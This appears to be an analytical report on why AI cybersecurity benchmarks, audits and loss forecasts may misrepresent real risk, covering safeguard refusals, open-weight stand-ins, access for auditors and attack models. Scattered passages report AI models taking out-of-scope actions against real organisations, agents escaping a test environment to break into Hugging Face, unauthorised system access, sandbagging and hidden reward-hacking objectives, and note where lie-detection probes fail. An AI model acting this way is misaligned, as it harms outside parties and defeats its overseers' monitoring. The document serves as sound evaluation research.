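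Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next round included newer models, but again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

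The mismatch may arise partly because a single index hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation of models, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needs judgement, which benchmarks probably cover less well.

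Chance could also account for some of the difference. With 11 tasks, as in October, the uncertainty depends on how much the gap between the two models varies from task to task. If the standard deviation of that gap were 20 points, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and a 17-point lead would be fairly convincing. If it were 30 points, the margin would be about 20, and the models might be equally good. The absence of passes also doesn't show that a model's true pass rate is near zero, because a model that could do 24% of all such tasks to the required standard would have about a 5% chance of failing 11 in a row.

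Epoch also removes tasks once AI can do them. Before publishing the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt and Epoch had partly automated that step. This is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it makes a total failure more likely, since the remaining tasks are those that models still fail. The October results therefore don't mean AI can do none of Epoch's work.

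A person grading by hand can see that a chart is too cluttered to be useful, which an automatic test would probably miss. But Epoch's staff applied their own house standards, and another employer might accept work they would send back. Graders who know an output came from AI may also judge it differently. Having several people grade the outputs without knowing who made them would show how much these effects matter.

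Another test of professional work ranks the two models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 14 specialised partners, in fields including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. The benchmark deliberately covers the fields where its designers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and it leaves out government and real estate. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation. Neither set is a random sample of office work, so the bank would learn more about which model to buy by trying both on a few dozen of its own past tasks.

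## Which AI models outsiders can examine

Outsiders, whether banks comparing models on their own past tasks or researchers studying AI risk, can test only the models that developers make available to them. The researchers usually either query a released model through the developer's interface, where safeguards make it refuse some requests, or download an open-weight model as a stand-in for stronger closed ones. They can't test some models at all. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Model 2, which the company used only internally and judged slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

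Even a test with perfectly representative targets can mislead if it examines the wrong model, or the right model under the wrong conditions.

### Refusals in SRE-Bench

The earlier SRE-Bench results came from models with the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Spence and colleagues also report results from an unrestricted setting that customers can't use. With the customer safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused so often that only 181 of the 262 binaries produced a gradable result. In the unrestricted setting, it fully solved 88.0% of the binaries on an average attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

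Safeguards were not the only difference between the two settings:

| | Public-facing runs | Unrestricted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | On, if the model has them | Off |
| Agent software | The same simple agent for every model | Codex for OpenAI models, Claude Code for Anthropic models |
| Limits | 500 steps and six hours | None |
| Reasoning effort | Each model's highest setting | Several settings for most models |
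| Attempts per binary | One | Four in most settings |
| Percentages based on | Graded binaries | All 262 binaries |

The last row alone can mislead because GPT-6 Astra's public-facing success rate, 82.3% of graded binaries, excludes games, while its unrestricted rate of 88.0% includes them. In the unrestricted runs, it solved only about 68% of games but about 94% of programs in the other three groups. For similar programs, the gap between the public-facing and unrestricted rates is therefore about 12 points rather than 6.

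If every ungraded binary counts as a failure, the public-facing rate falls to 56.9%, 31 points below the unrestricted rate. If GPT-6 Astra had solved the 81 ungraded binaries as often as it did in the unrestricted runs, the public-facing rate would have been about 23 points higher, so refusals could explain roughly three quarters of the gap. The other 8 points come from binaries it attempted. The limits probably contributed little to that difference, because its public-facing runs averaged only 61 calls to the model and 18 minutes.

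Refusals explain much less of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 30.5% of all binaries in the public-facing runs and 55.8% in the unrestricted runs at the highest effort. Eight of its public-facing runs were ungraded, which can account for at most 3 of the 25 percentage points. The safeguards may also have made some answers less useful without stopping the run. If they didn't, most of the gain must have come from the agent software and the larger budget.

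No Anthropic model appears in both settings, so the study can't show how much safeguards affected Anthropic's models. In the unrestricted runs, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate across the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1% when Spence and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions to explain how they graded the malware tasks.

Safeguards also distort comparisons between developers, because each developer's safeguards block different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's missing runs included all 64 game binaries, which are harmless, but at most 11 of the 64 malware binaries. Claude Fable 5.1's missing runs were mostly on malware. A public ranking of the two models therefore reflects their refusals as well as their skill.

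If the bank is worried about a criminal with an ordinary account, the public-facing result is more useful, provided the safeguards hold. It may still underestimate what a persistent criminal could do, because Spence and colleagues made only one attempt per binary. The unrestricted result is more relevant if the bank is worried about someone who stole the model, or an employee of the developer who could turn the safeguards off.

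Some outside testers get unrestricted access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards that come with released models. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and the test led the institute to tighten its controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Researchers who can use only the ordinary interface can't check how the model behaves without those safeguards.

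### Reasoning effort and repeated attempts

Even with safeguards off, the result depends heavily on how long the model is allowed to reason. The table shows the share of the 262 binaries that each of two models fully solved in the unrestricted runs.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, within four | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | GPT-6 Astra, within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
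| Low | – | – | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| Medium | 5.8% | 8.8% | 72.2% | 90.1% |
| High | 16.7% | 23.3% | 74.7% | 92.4% |
| Extra high | 41.2% | 53.8% | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| Maximum | 55.8% | 68.7% | 88.0% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.5% of the binaries at its highest effort with safeguards on, but far fewer at medium effort with safeguards off. An evaluator with special access who tests at a lower effort setting could therefore report less ability than an ordinary customer could get by paying for more reasoning.

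Repeated attempts did not make up for low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8.8% of binaries in four medium-effort attempts, using about 116,000 tokens per binary, and 41.2% in a single extra-high-effort attempt, using 143,000. With a 5.8% chance of success per medium-effort attempt, it would have solved about 21% within four attempts if every binary had been equally hard. It solved far fewer because it tended to solve the same binaries each time.

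GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% figure also depends on someone being able to recognise a correct solution. On 69 binaries, some of its four attempts succeeded and others failed, and the benchmark's private grader identified the successes. A user who picked one of the four answers at random would be right 88% of the time. Some users could do better by checking the result, such as by seeing whether an unpacked file opens properly.

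Few outsiders could afford to repeat the unrestricted evaluation, even with permission. Spence and colleagues put its cost at about $566,000 for 16,768 attempts by five models.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't get unrestricted access to a closed model often study an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

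The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

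When the leading models are improving quickly, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. In April, two months before GLM-5.2 appeared, AISI measured some of its largest jumps so far with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview sometimes completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11. A researcher who used GLM-5.2 in June as a stand-in for the strongest closed models would have badly underestimated them. AISI also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether later open-weight models will match the April jumps.

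The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the test. In DeepBinary's search for flaws in Windows, Kim and colleagues counted 13 to 19 findings for each of the three open-weight models and 25 to 116 for each of the closed flagship models. Without the disk-image targets, GPT-6 Sol's lead over the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would have fallen from about sixfold to about twofold.

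The closed model Grok 4.7 had more findings than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Kim and colleagues estimated a lower total for their potential bounties, at $57,500 compared with $68,000. Grok 4.7 also cost about 20 times as much to run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest reported score of all seven models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, so a researcher who chose a stand-in by its coding score might have expected it to find far more flaws than it did.

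Explanations of why one model fails may apply to other models even less well than its scores do. On SRE-Bench's protected binaries, GLM-5.2 earned no points, while protection barely affected GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who tested only GLM-5.2 could have concluded that such protection stops AI models from understanding a program. On small unprotected programs, however, an open-weight model can be a good stand-in for closed ones. Kimi K3, one such model, explained the two programs from the earlier study of human analysts about as well as the best closed models did.

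For some risks, the open-weight model is itself the model of interest. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor people who run their own copies, and AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. It can also be much cheaper to run. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both solved every time, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. A weaker model that people can run this cheaply and without supervision may cause more harm than its score suggests.

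### Audits with and without access to a model's internals

An auditor with only black-box access, meaning access through an interface, must judge a model by what it writes. This could be a serious problem if the model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test, because its score would then understate its ability. *AuditBench* (2026) refers to a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models.

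Another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's auditing game, tested whether outsiders could discover a hidden objective. The company trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the team with only an interface failed, whereas access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data led to success.

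The game suggests that deeper access can reveal things an interface hides, but it doesn't establish how much the access helped. Only one team was limited to the interface, so its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so it's hard to tell which mattered more.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access more systematically. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could use and how much of the audited model it could access.

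How much access helped depended on the question. In one audit, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the classifier's outputs.

In another audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It did better when it was also given the score behind the prediction and access to the classifier's internal layers.

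The last audit tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. Without access to any internal layers, a probe trained on 3,000 conversations scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, a probe scored 0.92 when trained on 100 conversations and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Access to further layers added little for most of the models. An auditor could therefore make up for much, but not all, of the missing access with more data.

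These scores are for the kind of lie Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on, in which a user's question followed an instruction to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access or data sometimes made the result worse, probably because the probe learned features specific to the training examples. An auditor may not know what kind of deception to expect, so white-box access could give false confidence.

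*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In three tests where a model kept a secret, this tool beat every earlier white-box method, though sometimes only slightly. It matched or beat the best black-box method in only two. An auditor with a good black-box method can therefore do better than one with full access and a poor tool.

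The lie-detection experiments also have a selection problem. Goyal and colleagues needed full control of the audited models to compare every level of access, so they used models with downloadable weights. With only the text of the replies, their probes scored from 0.78 on one model to 0.91 on another. Full access added 0.21 to the first score and 0.08 to the second. Neither figure necessarily applies to a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

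### Evidence that developers withhold

Access to a developer's records can matter as much as access to its model. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the report's internal version, which contained examples that the public version leaves out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

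Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The case for low risk is therefore weaker if tests on unrepresentative targets understate what the models can do.

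The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so they could not discover problems that the company had missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It asked for no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

Other reviews show that non-public evidence does not always make a company look worse. In March, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

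METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic heavily redacted the related assessment of its AI research, saying the details might help other developers advance. METR could still say which conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

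Deeper access also seems to let reviewers draw firmer conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters and has an interest in showing that its access is valuable.

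Outsiders had much less freedom after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation can answer the agreed questions but is unlikely to find a problem that neither side expected.

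Companies can discover problems while preparing records to share with outsiders. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some relevant records, and staff noticed the omission only while collecting material to share with METR. The missed records contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

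## From test results to forecasts of harm

Even an evaluator with full access to a model and its records learns only what the model can do. A bank, an insurer or a government also wants to know how much damage attackers will cause with it. To forecast this from a test score, someone has to estimate how many people will attack, how often they will try, what share of attempts will succeed and how much damage each success will do. The forecast multiplies these estimates together, and the choice of test targets can affect most of them.

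### From a score to a yearly loss

The table shows a simple forecast for attacks on private business software. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Value | How the choice of test targets matters |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 100 | A high public score may suggest that more people can attack than really can |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | Each attempt takes longer if the attacker must first reverse engineer a binary |
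| Target still has the flaw unpatched | 40% | Private products may receive updates later than public projects do |
| Attack works on such a target | 80% in a public test, 30% in reality | The test measures this step, but only on public targets |
| Nobody detects and stops the attack | 25% | Most benchmarks have no defenders |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | The loss depends on the victim, which the test does not include |

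A forecaster who uses the 80% success rate expects 400 successful attacks and a loss of $80 million a year. At the real rate of 30%, there would be 150 successful attacks and a loss of $30 million.

The public score can also enter the forecast more than once. The forecaster may have assumed 100 attackers because a success rate of 80% would attract newcomers. If a rate of 30% would attract only 60 people, the loss would fall to $18 million, making the forecast more than four times too high. Errors at other steps can partly offset this overestimate. If 80% of the private targets were unpatched instead of 40%, the loss would double to $36 million.

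### SaferAI's ransomware model

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and its co-authors have published the most detailed forecasts of this kind. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts this work among the few publications that the field's methods are based on.

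Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. An attacker must get through every step of the attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

One of the nine models covers ransomware groups, which lock a company's files and demand payment. It assumes groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, Murray and colleagues give such a group a 60% chance of getting into a network, 50% of running its own code there, 70% of gaining extra rights and 65% of moving to other machines. The five remaining steps have chances of between about 80% and 90%. Multiplied together, these give a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million,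 most of it for recovery rather than ransom. With ten groups that each make 200 attempts, the yearly loss is

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in Cybench and BountyBench from easiest to hardest. They then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate each number again for attackers with a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each expert gave a best guess, with upper and lower limits, for ten numbers at each of five levels of difficulty, making 50 guesses in all. The experts then discussed their guesses with each other and revised them.

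The human experts covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of expert. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model as a check. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

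The results are also very uncertain. With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range for the yearly ransomware loss is $8.8 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and publish them mainly so that others can see where they disagree.

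### What the model assumes about untested software

The benchmark tasks come from open-source projects and security contests, but the victims in the ransomware model are ordinary companies that run a mix of commercial products and open-source components with their own settings. The model has no separate number for how much harder or easier those systems are to attack than the tested ones, so each expert had to adjust for the difference in their head.

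Some human experts thought an AI able to solve the harder BountyBench tasks would get into almost any of these networks, since the tasks involve the kind of flaw that gives an attacker access. The simulated experts expected a smaller gain, partly because benchmark conditions differ from real ones. If the model had a separate number for the difference between benchmark and real conditions, readers could see how much of the disagreement that difference explains.

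Five of the ten numbers in the forecast depend on the BountyBench score: the chances of getting in, running code and gaining extra rights, the number of attackers, and their attempts per year. If success on open-source projects led experts to set each of these 20% too high, the estimated loss would be about 2.5 times what it should be. The figures without AI come from past incidents rather than benchmarks, so the same error would exaggerate the effect of AI.

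The error could also go in the other direction. Murray and colleagues used the BountyBench setting in which the agent has to find a flaw, but the ransomware groups they describe may exploit N-days, which are flaws someone else has already found. An AI model that is bad at finding flaws could still help such a group exploit a known one, so a low score might understate its help.

Converting scores to difficulty adds another problem. The best agent Murray and colleagues knew of had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113. Since the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, but it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

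The human experts had judged only five BountyBench tasks, so Murray and colleagues then looked for the hardest one ranked in the first 14. They chose a task from a project called LibreChat and ranked it 13th, but their own list of the five tasks gives its rank as 16th. If 16th is right, their rule would have selected a much easier task, ranked 3rd. The human estimate for current AI therefore depends partly on which rank is right.

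Cybench has a different weakness, saturation. The best models now solve about 93% of its tasks. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts expected models that saturate Cybench to give attackers meaningful help.

Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI would be better evidence than expert guesses. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests with representative numbers of people are uncommon, and nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's espionage unit.

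### Forecasts that start from a simulated network or from real attacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) dropped Cybench because it was saturated. They used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, as their main measure of capability. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

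They calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The figure rests on their own assumptions about attack volumes, success rates and the effect of access controls, and they call it illustrative. They also took the success rates for one group of attackers from the SaferAI ransomware model, so agreement between the two forecasts would be weak evidence that either is right.

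Their approach usefully treats finding flaws and breaking into networks as different abilities. They count one system's discovery of 203 zero-days in open-source projects as evidence that it can find flaws, but not that it can break into well-defended targets. A forecaster who treated these as one ability would be assuming that success on public code carries over to whole organisations.

Their discovery measure was already out of date when they published, though. They describe CyberGym as unsaturated because the success rate in 2025 was about 20%, but Mythos Preview had scored far higher three months before publication.

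Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) bases its tests on what attackers do. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, together with incident records from Google and its security company Mandiant. They used these to assemble a set of typical attacks, divided each into phases and asked experts how many resources each phase required. They then designed tests for the phases where AI could save attackers the most resources.

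This method makes testers less likely to measure a skill merely because public targets for it are available. For example, if attackers spend most of their effort on moving through a network undetected, testers using the method would measure that skill. But the method can include only attacks that someone observed, and it sets priorities for testing and defence rather than estimating a yearly loss. Murray and colleagues used its list of attack types as a starting point for their own scenarios, so the two approaches can be combined.

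Some AI developers set limits that don't require an estimate of loss. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Magic's limit is a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, and Meta's refers to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. These limits still depend on the target, since a flaw in OpenBSD might take a month to find when an equally harmful one in a neglected router takes a day.

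### Curl and Firefox

In spring 2026, two open-source projects reported very different results from Claude Mythos Preview. One was curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet and that much other software uses. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that the model's first scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code listed five flaws as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found. Its post, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), adds that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

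A forecaster who saw only the curl result might conclude that AI will find few flaws in well-maintained software, so attackers will gain little there. One who saw only the Firefox result might expect hundreds of unknown flaws in every major program, and a wave of attacks before anyone can fix those flaws. Across 1,000 projects, the curl result suggests 1,000 flaws and the Firefox result suggests 271,000.

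Much of the difference could come from the size of the programs and the effort spent searching them. At curl's rate of one flaw per 176,000 lines, a program would need about 48 million lines to contain 271 flaws. Firefox is far larger than curl, though probably not that large. Mozilla's team had also been working with AI models around the clock since February, whereas the curl figure comes from a single scan.

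Curl's code was well scrutinised but still contained dozens of flaws that one scan had missed, which makes the optimistic reading of the curl result hard to defend. When Stenberg first reported the model's single finding, many people explained it by saying that curl was among the most scrutinised code in existence (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that volunteers then searched the code again. The next release fixed 18 flaws, four of medium and 14 of low severity, including one that was 25 years old. By November, the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, compared with 188 in its whole history up to the spring.

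There are also reasons to be less alarmed by the Firefox result. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the release had just over 40 CVE entries, only three of which credited Claude, so many of the 271 flaws were probably minor. But one CVE entry can cover several related bugs, so there may have been more than three serious flaws. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. If so, the model mainly saves labour, and forecasters should raise their estimate of the number of attempts more than their estimate of the chance that each succeeds.

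The count also depends on who decides what is a flaw. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five of these to be security flaws, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw, so under the older standard the team's count would have been somewhere between five and 45.

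A larger sample of projects gives a less extreme figure. The reports on Anthropic's dashboard averaged about 7.5 flaws per project in early November. That average is a better starting point than the figure for curl or Firefox alone, but it covers only open-source projects, and maintainers may reject many of the reports.

Even a correct count of flaws would be of little use for forecasting losses. *Cyber Superstorms* reports that Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, more than in the previous 14 months combined, but argues that such totals are a poor guide to risk because many flaws are never exploited. Finding and fixing 271 flaws also leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. The Firefox result could therefore support a forecast of less harm to Firefox users and more harm to users of programs that nobody has scanned.

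### Who can read the source code

Defenders and attackers can both read an open-source project's code. The maker of a closed product can have an AI model scan the source code, but an attacker usually has to work from the binary or a live system. Results from tests where the model can read a program's open-source code may therefore be a fair guide to what the maker of a closed product could find, but overestimate what an attacker could find.

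In this invented example, a program contains 100 flaws, and a model finds 60% of them with the source code and 30% without it. The table shows how many flaws an attacker with this model would find if the defenders had already repaired every flaw they found.

| Scans by defenders | Attacker finds in a closed product | Attacker finds in an open project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 |
| One | 12 | 24 |
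| Three | 2 | 4 |

The closed product is safer when both are equally defended. But an open project that has been scanned once is safer than a closed product that has never been scanned, and an open project may attract more scans because any volunteer can run one. The table's figures are calculated as if each scan finds 60% of the remaining flaws. In practice, scans with the same model often find the same flaws, so later scans would help less than the table shows.

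The table also assumes that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. On Anthropic's dashboard, only about 12% of flaws have been patched. If defenders repaired that share of what they found in one scan of the open project, an attacker would find about 56 flaws instead of 24. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that faster discovery could create a systemic risk if repairs can't keep up.

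Harm depends on money as well as access to the code. In *A Mythos moment?* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements expects AI to strengthen both attack and defence but thinks the costs may favour attackers. It says the outcome will depend on who has the best tools, the computing power to run them and a financial reason to use them. A forecast based on a benchmark score alone leaves out these differences and treats both sides as equally capable.

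### Closing the source code

At least one company has closed its source code in response to AI. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, did so in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave security as the only reason and said that protecting customer data had to come first. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) quotes Pumfleet as saying the company would open its code again if the situation changed.

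A reader of the Slashdot report replied that AI can also repair open code. Whether this is enough depends on who runs the scans and how quickly the company can fix the flaws they find. A small company may receive more reports than it can handle, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw.

Another reply is that closing the code no longer hides much. A reader of the news site FOSS Force (2026) argued that AI is becoming so good at decompiling binaries that all software will soon be open source in practice. The results from SRE-Bench and DeepBinary give some support to this argument for products that customers install. The argument is weaker for a service that runs on the company's own machines, because outsiders can attack the service only as a live system.

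It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* reports that the old code also remains public as Cal.diy, a version for hobbyists. An attacker can look for flaws there and try them on the commercial service, as long as the two still share code. Closing the source should therefore protect the service more as the two versions diverge, if the company also keeps looking for flaws itself.

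One company's decision is weak evidence of how common such moves will be. If many companies did the same, public tests would become less representative, because the remaining open projects would be those whose owners felt able to defend open code. A forecaster who kept using the old ratio of public to private software would miss part of the change.

### What a patch reveals

A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In an open-source project, anyone can read the changed lines. For a closed product, an attacker can compare the old and new binaries. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview needed little more than such a comparison to trigger most of the Windows flaws. For software that runs only on a bank's own machines, outsiders may never see the patch.

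AI can therefore increase the harm from N-days even if it finds no new flaws. Suppose that 10,000 companies need a patch and that attackers normally take 20 days to build an attack from it. If 70% of the companies have updated by then, 3,000 are still exposed. If AI cuts the work to one day, when only 5% have updated, 9,500 are exposed, more than three times as many. A benchmark that measures only the discovery of new flaws would not detect this increase.

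In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) was mainly concerned about attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software, and expected them to increase over the following months. Chmura made this forecast three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when nearly all the published cases came from open-source software. The reasoning also applies to closed products, but the size of the increase would depend on how quickly their users update, which Anthropic had not tested.

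### What recorded attacks can confirm

A forecast based on tests should eventually match what happens to real victims, but records of real attacks also have selection bias. Like the catalogues of exploited flaws, they miss attacks that nobody noticed. They also miss attacks that some victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is especially hard to estimate.

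Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and they estimate worldwide losses at about 30 times that amount. The two figures measure different things, since the FBI's complaints come mostly from one country and the worldwide estimate includes spending on defence. But a forecaster who started from the FBI figure would predict far less AI-assisted harm than one who started from the worldwide estimate, even with the same assumptions about AI.

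It is harder still to tell which attacks involved AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence comes mainly from incident reports and from companies that track attackers, and it is rarely enough to say with confidence whether AI was involved. An increase in attacks may be due to AI or to something unrelated.

AI developers can see how people misuse their own services, but not what people do with open-weight models. Their reports probably include too many careless attackers and too few skilled ones. The number of reported cases may also rise only because developers are looking harder. A lack of reported attacks on a type of software is therefore weak evidence that AI can't attack it. A high score on public code is also weak evidence of AI's ability to attack that software.

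Murray and colleagues compared part of their ransomware model with real payments. By their figures, each group earns about $2.1 million a year in ransom. Across the roughly 3,000 people they believe do this work, the total is about $600 million, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024. This supports the overall size of the estimate without AI, but it can't confirm the separate numbers behind it, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total. It also doesn't test the estimates for attackers with AI, which are the ones that depend on Cybench and BountyBench.

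## Checking results from private targets

Records of real attacks can't show how well AI handles private software, so someone has to test models on it. The bank could test them on its own payment software, which is exactly the right target, but nobody outside the bank could repeat the test, and the bank would have a reason not to publish a bad result. AI developers and security companies have an incentive to report impressive findings, which attract customers.

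The software's owners may also want secrecy. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners in Project Glasswing had asked for the programme's confidentiality agreements. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained that Anthropic's announcement came with a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

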